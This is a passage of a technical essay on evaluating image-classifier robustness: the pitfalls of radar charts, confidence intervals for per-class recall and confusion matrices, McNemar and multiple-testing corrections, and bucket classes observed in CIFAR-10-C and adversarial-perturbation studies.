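Dividing each model's errors by those of a reference model also changes the shape of a radar chart. When AlexNet is the reference, its outline becomes a regular polygon, with 100% on every axis, even though fog obscures objects far more than a change in brightness does. The other outlines show each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to AlexNet. ResNet-50, for example, has a corruption error of 57% on brightness and 89% on glass blur. Its clean error is 55% of AlexNet's, so it keeps almost all of its advantage when the brightness changes and loses most of it under glass blur. Axes that end at 100% would cut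 off some models, such as SqueezeNet, a small network that reached 134% on JPEG compression.

### What one corner averages over

Each corner of the outline is an average. On an ImageNet-C axis it covers five severities, so two models with the same average can fail in different ways. If one model's accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, 75%, 70% and then 40% as severity rises, and another's stays at 70%, both have 70% on the axis. *AgroVisNet*, a radish and potato classifier, follows the first pattern, with a sudden drop at severity five. The corruption error divides a model's average error over the severities by the reference model's, so the severities at which the reference model makes many errors influence it most.

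The value also averages over random details. In ImageNet-C, each image gets its own random fog pattern, and a new set of patterns would give a slightly different accuracy. An engineer who builds her own test chooses the range of the random settings. An axis labelled "rotation" could cover tilts of up to 10 degrees, as when someone holds a phone carelessly, or every angle up to 180 degrees. She should write the range on the chart, since readers can't tell from the label which test she ran.

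Each accuracy plotted on the chart is an average over classes. With ten equally large classes, an accuracy of 70% could mean 70% in every class, or 100% in seven classes and 0% in the other three.

### Area and the order of the axes

Many radar charts have filled outlines, which encourage readers to compare areas, and some studies compare the areas explicitly. *Performance of woven fabrics for absorbent applications* ranks six fabric samples by the area of their radar charts, but warns that the top-ranked sample may not be the best for absorbency, the fabrics' intended purpose. The fourth and fifth samples differ in area by about 2%, and reordering the axes might well close that gap.

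The formula for the area explains why. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the values on $n$ evenly spaced axes. Lines from the centre to the corners divide the polygon into $n$ triangles. Each triangle has two neighbouring values as sides, with an angle of $2\pi/n$ between them, so its area is $\tfrac{1}{2} r_i r_{i+1} \sin(2\pi/n)$. The total is

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i r_{i+1}, \qquad r_{n+1} = r_1.$$

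The area of a polygon on a radar chart grows with the square of the scores. The polygon for a model with 90% accuracy on every axis has 2.25 times the area of the polygon for a model with 60%, although the first model classifies only 1.5 times as many images correctly. If the axes start at 50% instead of zero, the distances from the centre become 40 and 10 points, and the larger polygon has 16 times the area of the smaller one.

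The sum contains only products of neighbouring values, so the order of the axes affects the area. On six axes, the values 9, 1, 9, 1, 9, 1 give an area of about 23.4. Reordering them as 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1 gives about 78.8. A model that scores 5 on every axis has the same mean and an area of about 65.0, which is larger than the uneven model's area in the first order and smaller in the second.

A little algebra shows what the area responds to:

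$$\sum_i r_i r_{i+1} = \sum_i r_i^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (r_i - r_{i+1})^2.$$

The sum of squares is the same whatever the order of the axes. The second term grows with the jumps between neighbouring axes, so a jagged outline always encloses less area than a smooth one with the same values. The jaggedness need not reflect anything about the model. *Off the radar*, an article in Significance critical of these charts, shows how simply reordering the axes turns a hat-like eight-sided shape into something like a triangle.

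With three axes, the area doesn't depend on their order. Each axis is next to both of the others, so the sum of the products of neighbouring values is always $r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_1$. *Robust metabolic syndrome risk score based on triangular areal similarity* uses this property to score patients on five risk factors, by drawing ten charts with three factors each. Tagscherer's chart of rotation, cropping and noise also has three axes, so reordering them wouldn't change its area.

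The number of different charts grows quickly with the number of axes. There are $n!$ ways to list $n$ axes, but rotating or reflecting the chart leaves its area unchanged, so only $(n-1)!/2$ orders are distinct. This gives one order for three axes, three for four, and about 43.6 billion for the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

Changing the order of the axes on a radar chart can reverse a ranking by polygon area, even with only four axes. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* (Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2020) compares 13 dietary oils and fats by their effects on four blood lipids, with scores from 0 to 1. Safflower oil scores 0.90 for total cholesterol, 0.82 for LDL, 0.06 for HDL and 0.68 for triglycerides. Flaxseed oil has more even scores of 0.59, 0.71, 0.47 and 0.56. With the axes in that order, safflower oil covers 36.0% of the largest possible polygon and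 flaxseed oil 33.7%. If LDL and HDL swap places, safflower oil drops to 31.8% while flaxseed oil falls only to 33.5%, which puts flaxseed oil ahead.

Comparing areas is safe in one case, when one model scores at least as high as the other on every axis. Every product in its sum is then at least as large, so its area is too, whatever the order of the axes. But readers don't need the area in this case, because they can already see that one outline lies inside the other.

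### Attempts to repair the chart

One response is to choose the axis order by a rule. *Multidimensional mechanics*, which compares biological materials, uses the order that gives the largest total area. For a single outline, by the identity above, this order has the smallest sum of squared jumps between adjacent values.

Dorador (2025), in *Optimizing Feature Ordering in Radar Charts for Multi-Profile Comparison*, minimises jumps directly, and for several outlines at once. For each candidate order, the method calculates the average jump between neighbouring axes in each outline and takes the largest of these averages. It chooses the order with the smallest result and breaks ties by the largest single jump. Dorador searches all $n!$ orders and considers this feasible up to about ten axes, or 3.6 million orders. Skipping rotations and reflections would cut that to 181,440, and 12 axes would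 need about 20 million, so the practical limit is probably somewhat higher than Dorador suggests. Dorador also says that people struggle to read more than about ten axes, but leaves tests with readers to future work.

An optimised axis order can make robustness charts hard to compare, because the best order depends on the models in the chart and adding one model could rearrange all the axes. Keeping the four groups of ImageNet-C in their usual order makes the charts comparable and puts related distortions next to each other. The areas would still be arbitrary, but the analyst would not have chosen the order after seeing the results.

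Other designers change the shape instead. Daly and colleagues prefer the spie chart, which gives each outcome its own slice of a circle, with the score as the radius. With equal slices and scores from 0 to 1, the share of the circle that the slices cover is

$$A^{\text{std}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2,$$

which no longer depends on the order. A designer can also make a slice wider to give it more weight, so the food app's engineer could widen the one for noise. The squares remain, however, and they reward uneven models. The values 9, 1, 9, 1, 9, 1 have a mean square of 41, compared with 25 for a steady 5. For an app that must work in all conditions, this preference seems backwards.

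The origami plot, which *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) uses to compare methods of anonymising data, adds an auxiliary axis between each pair of real ones. Each score then forms its own spike, whose area doesn't depend on its neighbours. If all the auxiliary points lie at the same distance $a$ from the centre, each spike consists of two triangles with an angle of $\pi/n$ at the centre, and the total area is

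$$A = a \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

This area is proportional to the mean score, so it does not depend on the order of the axes or on the squares of the scores. But it adds no information beyond the mean, which the analyst could print under the chart.

### Two models on fifteen corruptions

The first section compared two concept-based classifiers, SEG-MIL-CBM and Label-Free CBM, on Gaussian noise and brightness. They make a good test because results exist for all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Both models identify concepts that people can understand and use them to choose a label. SEG-MIL-CBM does this separately for different regions of the picture, while Label-Free CBM treats the picture as a whole. The plot below shows the errors of SEG-MIL-CBM (S) and Label-Free CBM (L), averaged over the five severities. The rows run from the largest advantage for S to the largest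 advantage for L.

```
                 S     L        0.2       0.3       0.4       0.5       0.6
Gaussian noise 0.459 0.628                                 S----------------L
Shot noise     0.432 0.552                              S-----------L
Glass blur     0.516 0.634                                       S----------L
Motion blur    0.315 0.411                   S--------L
Contrast       0.257 0.335             S-------L
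Zoom blur      0.282 0.342               S-----L
Elastic        0.317 0.352                   S--L
Frost          0.289 0.307                S-L
Impulse noise  0.551 0.565                                          S-L
Defocus blur   0.271 0.285              S-L
JPEG           0.345 0.358                      SL
Fog            0.254 0.254            =
Snow           0.291 0.352                L-----S
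Brightness     0.174 0.240    L------S
Pixelation     0.407 0.484                            L------S
```

The two figures in each row follow the order of the letters in the plot, with the lower error first, so the left-hand figure in the last three rows is for Label-Free CBM.

SEG-MIL-CBM has a lower average error than Label-Free CBM, 0.358 compared with 0.393. It does better on 11 corruptions, ties on fog, and does worse on snow, brightness and pixelation. More than half of its net advantage comes from Gaussian and shot noise. This is a good reason to choose it for noisy photographs from dim restaurants, but Label-Free CBM would be better for an app whose pictures vary mainly in brightness.

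On a radar chart of the same errors, the outline for SEG-MIL-CBM would lie inside its rival's on most axes and outside it on three. The outlines would cross between axes, at points that correspond to no measurement. If the axes showed accuracy instead of error, SEG-MIL-CBM would have the larger area whatever the order of the axes, because its lead in the average is big enough. Comparing areas would therefore favour the same model as comparing averages, and neither comparison would show the three axes on which SEG-MIL-CBM does worse.

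Grouping the corruptions would also hide some differences between the models. With one axis each for noise, blur, weather and digital effects, Label-Free CBM beats SEG-MIL-CBM only on weather, with an average error of 0.257 compared with 0.284. The chart would not show its clear win on pixelation, which belongs to the digital group, where SEG-MIL-CBM is slightly ahead overall.

The dot plot has no area to mislead the reader, and all its values share one straight scale. Sorting its rows by the size of the difference puts the three defeats together at the bottom. Observable's *Avoid radar charts* points out that a radar chart is a line chart in polar coordinates. A radar chart does give each model a single compact shape, which may be enough for three or four axes and two models with large differences. Experiments are needed to establish whether people read such shapes accurately, but the dot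 plot gives a more direct comparison of two crossing profiles across 15 corruptions.

### Metrics that repeat each other

When the axes are metrics, an outline can also reflect the same evidence several times. MindArmour, a toolbox for testing and defending models built with the MindSpore framework, includes a function, RadarMetric, that plots a model's robustness on several metrics. According to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.visual_metrics*, the user supplies the metric names, a row of normalised values for each outline, and a legend. The function spaces the axes evenly, clockwise from the top in the order supplied, and fills each outline with a faint colour. The plot ends at 1. By default, the function omits the scale marks above zero, so readers can see the shapes but can't read off the values.

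The built-in example compares two outlines, "before" and "after", on five metrics of an adversarial attack. The "before" outline is larger on every axis; its misclassification rate, for example, is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for "after". According to MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, higher values of three of these metrics mean a more successful attack: the misclassification rate, the structural similarity between original and altered images, and the estimate of noise tolerance. The smaller outline is therefore better for the defender on those axes, though a reader might take the larger one for the more robust model.

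The toolbox's metrics for defences point in different directions as well. In MindSpore's documentation, a higher change in accuracy means a better defence, but so does a lower change in confidence. Two further metrics are the correction rate, which should be high, and the sacrifice rate, which should be low. If the correction rate is the share of all inputs that go from wrong to right, and the sacrifice rate is the share that go from right to wrong, then

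$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{correction rate} - \text{sacrifice rate}.$$

Case B in the previous section had 15 gains and 25 losses among 120 images. That gives a correction rate of 12.5%, a sacrifice rate of 20.8% and a change in accuracy of −8.3 percentage points. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so a chart with an axis for each contains only two independent findings, although it appears to contain three.

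The familiar metrics overlap in the same way. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, and on a test set with equally large classes, such as CIFAR-10, accuracy equals macro recall. GeoPrior's *Compare compact score profiles with plot_radar_scores* describes a function that can calculate every axis from one list of correct labels and one list of predictions. If the test set contains unusually easy pictures, most of those scores will probably be high together. Four high scores from one set of predictions are therefore much weaker evidence than high scores on four separate sets of images. The metrics can still be useful together, since high recall with low precision indicates a bucket class.

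Daly and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights of related outcomes to avoid double counting. As printed, their formula increases the double counting, because it weights each outcome by the sum of its squared correlations with all the outcomes, including itself. Suppose that two of three metrics are perfectly correlated and the third is uncorrelated with them. The sums are 2, 2 and 1, so the correlated pair gets 80% of the weight, compared with 67% under equal weights. Weighting each metric by the reciprocal of its sum would give the pair half the weight.

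## How many images a claim about a class or a distortion needs

An ImageNet class has 50 test images, so one extra mistake lowers its recall by two percentage points. If blur lowers a classifier's recall for strawberries from 74% to 70%, the classifier has made two more mistakes. Another 50 photographs might show no drop.

### The margin around one class

The usual estimate of this uncertainty treats the test images as a random sample of all images of the class. If the classifier labels a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is

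$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If many analysts each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true recall. With 50 images and a recall of 70%, the margin of error is 12.7 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. With 1,000 images, as in a class of CIFAR-10-C, and a recall of 60%, the margin is 3.0 points. For a recall near 70%, a margin of 5 points requires about 320 images, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,000.

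Testing on images from the other 999 classes doesn't reduce the margin of error for strawberries. An accuracy of 70% on all 50,000 ImageNet images has a margin of 0.4 points, but the margin for strawberries is still almost 13. Lovell, Capra and colleagues warn of the same problem with rare classes in large test sets in *Never mind the metrics* (2022).

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If the classifier gets all 50 images right, the margin is zero, as though it could never fail on that class. If it gets 49 right, the interval extends to 101.9%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

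$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The 95% Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100% for 50 correct answers out of 50, and 89.5% to 99.6% for 49. For 35 out of 50 it is 56.2% to 80.9%, which is close to the ordinary normal-approximation interval.

It is less clear how small a sample has to be before it needs a Wilson interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests and deliberately name no cut-off. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, ran simulations based on 12 medical classification tasks. The ordinary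 interval did poorly in these too, but Wilson's advantage over the bootstrap, a resampling method, mattered only below 25 cases. Since Wilson takes one line of code, it makes sense to use it for every ImageNet class and for any recall close to 0% or 100%. The ordinary formula is fine for a recall of 60% on 1,000 images.

### Cells, blocks and columns

A confusion matrix for ImageNet spreads 50,000 images over a million cells, an average of 0.05 per cell. Most of those images are on the diagonal. At 70% accuracy, 15,000 errors remain for 999,000 other cells. If chance alone scattered them, an analyst could expect these counts:

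| Part of the matrix | Off-diagonal cells | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One cell | 1 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Block of 10 classes | 90 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| One column | 999 | 15 | 3.9 |

About 110 cells would contain two or more errors by chance, so two errors in the same cell are no evidence that the classifier tends to confuse those classes. Column totals can reveal a pattern that individual cells don't show. Suppose noise turns one class into a bucket class that receives 2% of all errors, or 300 images. Each cell in its column would contain only 0.3 errors on average, and about three quarters of them would be empty, but the column would contain 300 errors where chance would give 15. Likewise, 40 errors within a block of ten classes would be far more than chance could explain.

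A single cell of the confusion matrix can be informative if its count is large. If the classifier labels 20 of 50 strawberry images as one particular other fruit, the Wilson interval for the rate of that confusion is 28% to 54%. For 5 of 50 it is 4% to 21%, and an empty cell is still compatible with a rate of up to 7%.

Cells in a CIFAR-10 confusion matrix are easier to interpret because each row has 1,000 images. In the clean matrix of *ShiftGuard* (2026), the largest errors are 67 dogs labelled cat and 66 cats labelled dog. The interval for the rate of dogs labelled cat is 5.3% to 8.4%, so the confusion is clearly real, but a difference of one image is no evidence that the model mistakes dogs for cats more often than the reverse.

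### Bayesian confusion matrices

Bayesian methods assign each cell a probability distribution, even if its count is zero. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, do this for a classifier that sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes. They treat row $i$ of the matrix, with counts $C_{i1},\dots,C_{i4}$, as draws from unknown probabilities $\theta_i$. Before the test, every set of probabilities is equally likely. Afterwards,

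$$\theta_i \mid C \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1+C_{i1},\dots,1+C_{i4}),$$

which amounts to adding one imaginary image to each cell. The classifier recognised all 60 welds with a defect called lack of penetration. With the imaginary images, its estimated recall is 61/64, or 95.3%, with a 95% interval of 89.0% to 99.0%. Each empty cell in that row gets an estimate of 1.6%. This matters because Di Francesco and colleagues multiply the probabilities by the costs of repairs and failures. If they had used the raw zero, missing this defect would have added nothing to the expected cost.

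For ImageNet, the same starting assumption would add 1,000 imaginary images to the 50 real ones in each row. A class with 35 correct answers would then get an estimated recall of 36/1,050, or 3.4%, rather than the observed 70%. An analyst could instead add a thousandth of an image per cell, or merge all the wrong answers into one category.

In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) applied a similar model to 24 published two-class classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine. The original publications gave confidence intervals for only one of them. A classifier that estimated the purity of cocaine, for example, had recognised all 26 high-purity samples and 6 of 8 low-purity ones. The Bayesian intervals for these two recognition rates were 89% to 100% and 43% to 95%. Tötsch and Hoffmann also criticised an earlier Bayesian method that calculates scores from simulated confusion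 matrices of the same size as the original. With only one test sample, every accuracy calculated this way is either 0% or 100%. Calculating scores directly from the cell probabilities avoids this.

The Bayesian approach also works for F1, which isn't a simple proportion. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals for F1 contained the true value about as often as they should, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. The bootstrap remains common. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two networks on images of gastrointestinal disease, uses a Wilson interval for accuracy and a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for each class's F1.

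### Losses against gains

A before-and-after comparison uses the same images twice, and a test of the change should take this into account. McNemar's test uses the images that the classifier got right in one run and wrong in the other, both of which the transition table records. Let $b$ be the number of losses and $c$ the number of gains. If the transformation had no net effect, each changed image would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is

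$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In the earlier class of 120 images, case A had 10 losses and no gains, so the statistic is 100/10, or 10. Case B had 25 losses and 15 gains, so it is 100/40, or 2.5. Both cases have a net loss of 10, but only case A is significant, because ten changes all in one direction would rarely happen by chance, whereas a 25-to-15 split is not very unusual. The test ignores pairs with the same outcome both times, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains.

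The formula is an approximation that is accurate only when there are enough changed images. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25, as in case A. If there were no net effect, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as case A's (the exact p-value) would be $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.002, so case A remains significant.

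The result for case B does not show that noise is harmless, because the test only concerns whether losses outnumber gains in general.

An interval for the change is more informative than the test alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference for each test item, then the standard error of those differences. For case A, this gives a drop of 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from 3.4 to 13.3. For case B, the interval runs from a drop of 18.6 points to a gain of 1.9. Treating the clean and noisy runs as separate samples would give a margin of 11.5 points in both cases and miss the clear drop in case A.

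Small classes also make it easy to miss a real effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated two classifiers that truly differed in accuracy. McNemar's test detected the difference only about a quarter of the time with 500 test items, and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. For a single class, suppose that noise changes 20% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. An analyst then needs about 630 images of that class for an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of 5 percentage points, and about 155 for a loss of 10 points. With ImageNet's 50 images per class, the loss has to be roughly 17 points for the same chance of detection.

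### Testing many classes and distortions

Ten classes and 15 distortion types give 150 tests. Even if no distortion had any net effect, 7 or 8 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. For ImageNet-C, with 15,000 combinations, 750 would be. These false positives may also cluster by class, because all 15 tests for a class use the same clean run. If the classifier happens to do unusually well on the clean cat images in the test set, every distortion will tend to look as if it hurts performance on cats.

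The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m},$$

and reports the first $k$ results. With 150 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00033 to pass without support from the others. Case A, at about 0.002, would fail on that basis. But if 40 of the tests had p-values below 0.013, all 40 would pass, including case A. André and colleagues used this procedure for 3,078 tests.

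For a few comparisons chosen in advance, the simpler Bonferroni correction is enough. *REFORM-3D* (2026), which evaluates models for medical scans, applies it to three planned comparisons by dividing the 5% significance threshold by three. If the food app's engineer decided before testing that she only cared about curry in noisy photographs, she would have one test and need no correction.

### Five severities of one image

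Hendrycks and Dietterich reused the same photographs at all five severities, so each class has 250 results per corruption type but only 50 photographs. If an analyst treated the results as independent, a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of 5.7 points. But if the classifier got each photograph either right at every severity or wrong at every severity, the extra results would add no information and the margin would be 12.7 points. The correct margin is usually between the two.

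Miller describes the same problem in tests of language models. One such test, MGSM, contains the same mathematics problems in many languages. When he allowed for the links between versions of a problem, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. His formula adds a term for each pair of results from the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ig}-\bar{s})(s_{jg}-\bar{s}).$$

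Here $s_{ig}$ is 1 if answer $i$ in group $g$ is right and 0 if wrong, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. For ImageNet-C, each photograph is a group. When its five answers tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Bootstrapping by image handles the same problem without a special formula. For each class, the analyst draws 50 photographs at random with replacement, keeping each photograph's clean prediction together with its predictions at all five severities. The analyst calculates the score from these, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works for recall, F1, a cell of the difference matrix or a corruption error. Resampling the 250 predictions separately would treat predictions for the same photograph as independent and make the interval too narrow.

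Resampling still requires a reasonable number of photographs. If the classifier gets all 50 photographs right at every severity, every resample also gives 100%, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals in small samples, while a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups performed well.

Whether a published difference is convincing can depend on how closely results at different severities are related. In the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10-C, SEG-MIL-CBM's error under JPEG compression was 1.3 points lower than Label-Free CBM's. With 50,000 independent results per model, the margin of error for this gap would be 0.6 points. If each image's results were identical at all five severities, the margin would be 1.3 points, as large as the gap. Comparing the two models image by image would probably narrow the margin,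 but this requires their individual predictions.

None of these intervals covers the effect of retraining. *REFORM-3D* likewise notes that its own intervals apply only to fixed trained models. A claim that one network design is more robust to blur than another needs several trained copies of each design, as well as enough images.

### Wrong labels

Larger samples reduce sampling error but not label error. Suppose that 2% of the test images labelled "cat" actually show dogs. A perfect classifier would appear to misclassify 2% of cats as dogs, whether the test set had 1,000 images labelled "cat" or 100,000. A rate of 1% or 2% in the cat-to-dog cell would therefore be weak evidence of a fault in the classifier, however narrow the confidence interval. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so a single wrong label affects 2% of a class.

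Subtracting the clean matrix removes a wrong label's effect only if the classifier gives the same answer for the clean and transformed images. If a dog is mislabelled as a cat, and the classifier calls it a dog in the clean image but a cat under noise, the new mistake appears as a gain in the difference matrix. This could explain some of the 15 gains in case B.

An analyst can estimate the floor by having a second team label the same images. Some of the Apple practitioners whom Görtler and colleagues surveyed already use confusion matrices to compare two teams' labels. Each off-diagonal cell shows how often the teams disagree about a pair of classes. The classifier's count in that cell should be well above the teams' count before the analyst attributes the errors to the classifier. If a cell holds only a few images, looking at them may be quicker.

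### Drawing the uncertainty

Di Francesco and colleagues plot, for each cell, a curve showing how likely each value of the cell's probability is. This works for their 16 cells but not for a million. In a larger difference matrix, a designer could fade the cells whose intervals include zero and show the exact interval when the user points at a cell. The legend should say that a faded cell means an uncertain change, because readers might otherwise take it to mean no change.

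A short bar along each axis of a radar chart can show the confidence interval. For an accuracy of 70% on the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10-C at one severity, the bar would extend only 0.9 points each way. On the 1,000 test images in Advis, an interactive tool with both charts, it would extend 2.8 points. If the axes showed the recall of one ImageNet class, each bar would extend almost 13 points, and many dents in the outline could be due to chance.

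Joining the ends of the bars into a shaded band overstates the certainty of the whole outline. If fifteen 95% intervals were independent, the chance that all of them contained their true values would be only 46%.

Two models or conditions can differ even when their separate intervals overlap. In case A, the intervals of 67% to 83% for clean images and 58% to 75% under noise overlap, but the interval for the paired difference clearly excludes zero. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends showing the interval for the paired difference when claiming that one system improves on another. For 15 distortions, a designer could draw these intervals on a dot plot like the earlier one, with a vertical line at zero.

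## What benchmark measurements show about classes and distortions

CIFAR-10-C has enough images to measure fairly small changes in the recall of one class, but most papers that use it report only accuracy over all ten classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was an early exception and broke down the results of ResNet-56 by class.

### Dogs and frogs in CIFAR-10-C

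The network's mean accuracy was 93.7% on clean images and most likely 41.6% under Gaussian noise. The second figure is slightly uncertain because the paper lists nine conditions but only eight means. Matched in order, the means are 59.5% for adversarial examples, 91.9% for a change in brightness, 75.0% for a change in contrast and 41.6% for Gaussian noise. It is unclear how the other three means (79.8%, 74.2% and 86.5%) match the four remaining corruptions (defocus blur, frost, fog and pixelation).

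The weakest class depended on the transformation. The cat class was weakest on adversarial examples, while the dog class was weakest under most of the natural corruptions and did much worse than the other classes under frost and pixelation.

Gaussian noise made class 7 a bucket class. Its recall was far higher than that of any other class, and the network also gave its label to many images of other classes. Benz and colleagues don't name class 7, but they identify class 4 as the cat and class 6 as the dog, so in the usual order of CIFAR-10, class 7 is the frog. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead counts from zero, with the cat as class 3 and the dog as class 5, which would make class 7 the horse.

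The high recall for frogs is therefore weak evidence that the network could recognise a noisy frog. Another experiment in the same paper shows that recall can easily rise for the wrong reason. Benz and colleagues tried to improve the network's accuracy on cats by weighting errors on cats more heavily in training. The last column below follows from the other two results, because all ten classes have the same number of test images.

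| Weight on cats | Accuracy on cats | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% | 56.9% |

With a weight of 100, the network recognised almost every cat but misclassified about 3,880 of the 9,000 other images. If it labelled even half of those as cats, only about a third of its "cat" predictions were right. These were clean images, so one class can collect many misclassified images from other classes even without distortion.

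On clean images, different networks tend to be weak on the same classes. Benz and colleagues compared the class profiles of several designs using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two networks have the same pattern of strong and weak classes. Every pair scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the training settings made little difference. They conclude that the weak classes depend more on the data than on the network, and suspect that networks do badly on cats and dogs because the two look alike. But they tested the corruptions on only one network, so the bucket class could be specific to that network.

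A much larger dataset could settle this. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, evaluated 6,466 small networks, all trained the same way. They stored a confusion matrix for each network on each of the 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C, or 484,950 matrices in total. The paper shows only the matrices for clean images, summed over all the networks. Anyone with the files could count how many networks have a bucket class under Gaussian noise and check whether it is always the frog.

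Jung and colleagues ranked the networks by accuracy on each corruption at severity three and found that the rankings were mostly uncorrelated. A network that is accurate on blurred images may therefore be inaccurate on noisy ones. Yet accuracy averaged over all corruptions rose fairly steadily with accuracy on clean images, so an engineer who saw only the averages might assume that the best network on clean images was the best choice for every distortion.

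### Clocks and elephants

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) imitate the edits people make to get forbidden pictures past a website's automatic filter, whereas common corruptions imitate accidental damage from causes such as bad weather and cheap cameras. Their 22 obfuscations include rotation, swirls, overlaid text and repainting the picture in the style of a texture. They looked for settings that fooled a large network, then checked 50 examples by eye and chose milder settings if more than two were unrecognisable. The pictures come from 207 ImageNet classes, which they sorted into 16 broad groups such as dog, car and clock.

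Confusion matrices for a ResNet-50 v2 on clean images and on each obfuscation show that the obfuscations made some familiar errors more frequent, such as confusing dogs with bears, or cars with vans and trucks. They also caused new errors. After a perspective transformation, which distorts the picture and surrounds it with black, the network labelled many images of all kinds as clocks. After texturing, it labelled many as elephants.

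Stimberg and colleagues suggest that a distorted picture on a black background may look like a clock on a wall, and that some of the textures are grey like elephant skin. They didn't test either explanation, but doing so would be easy. If they are right, using a white background should reduce the number of clock predictions, and removing the grey textures should reduce the number of elephant predictions.

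The way the benchmark assigns images to groups may also contribute. The network calculates a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the benchmark chooses the group whose classes have the highest average probability. There are 109 dog classes but only three clock classes. If the network gives the dog classes a total probability of 90% and the clock classes 3%, the averages are 0.8% for dogs and 1% for clocks, so the benchmark records a clock. This hardly matters when the network is nearly certain, but it could matter after a strong obfuscation. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because airplanes, cleavers and rotisseries have only one class each and would benefit even more than clocks.

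The unequal group sizes also affect average accuracy. Dogs make up 53% of the images, so Stimberg and colleagues give each group the same weight. By this measure, the best CLIP model, which matches images to text, classified 55.5% of images correctly under all three of the obfuscations reserved for testing. Without the weighting, the figure was 28.8%. Dogs and birds together make up 76% of the images, so the model can have classified at most 38% of the images in these two groups correctly, which the weighted average alone would not show.

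### Dominant labels

Researchers had already found bucket classes in adversarial attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change the label a network gives to most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to the pattern that does, then reduces the result to the permitted size. It repeats this until the pattern changes enough of the labels.

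A pattern that altered pixel values by at most 10, in images whose largest values were around 250, changed the label GoogLeNet predicted for 78.9% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For other networks, the share was as high as 93.7%. These figures include every changed prediction, whether or not the new label was wrong.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from one class to another if most images of the first ended up with the second label. The graph fell into separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed to the same label, which they call a dominant label. In a confusion matrix, the dominant labels would appear as several vertical lines, each crossing different rows. The arrows don't show how many images changed label, so a class that lost 51% of its images to a dominant label looks the same as one that lost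 them all.

Nothing in the algorithm favours particular labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesise that the dominant labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images, so a change in almost any direction is likely to end up in one of them. A later paper, *FG-UAP* (2022), used its own attack and found that, in every network it tested, the most frequent label was the one the network gave to the pattern itself. This suggests that the network's output depends mostly on the pattern and little on the photograph underneath.

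The same check would work for ordinary distortions. An analyst could add Gaussian noise to a blank grey image, or give the network the black border from the perspective transformation with no picture inside it. If the network labelled these inputs "frog" and "clock", the distortion alone would be enough to produce each label.

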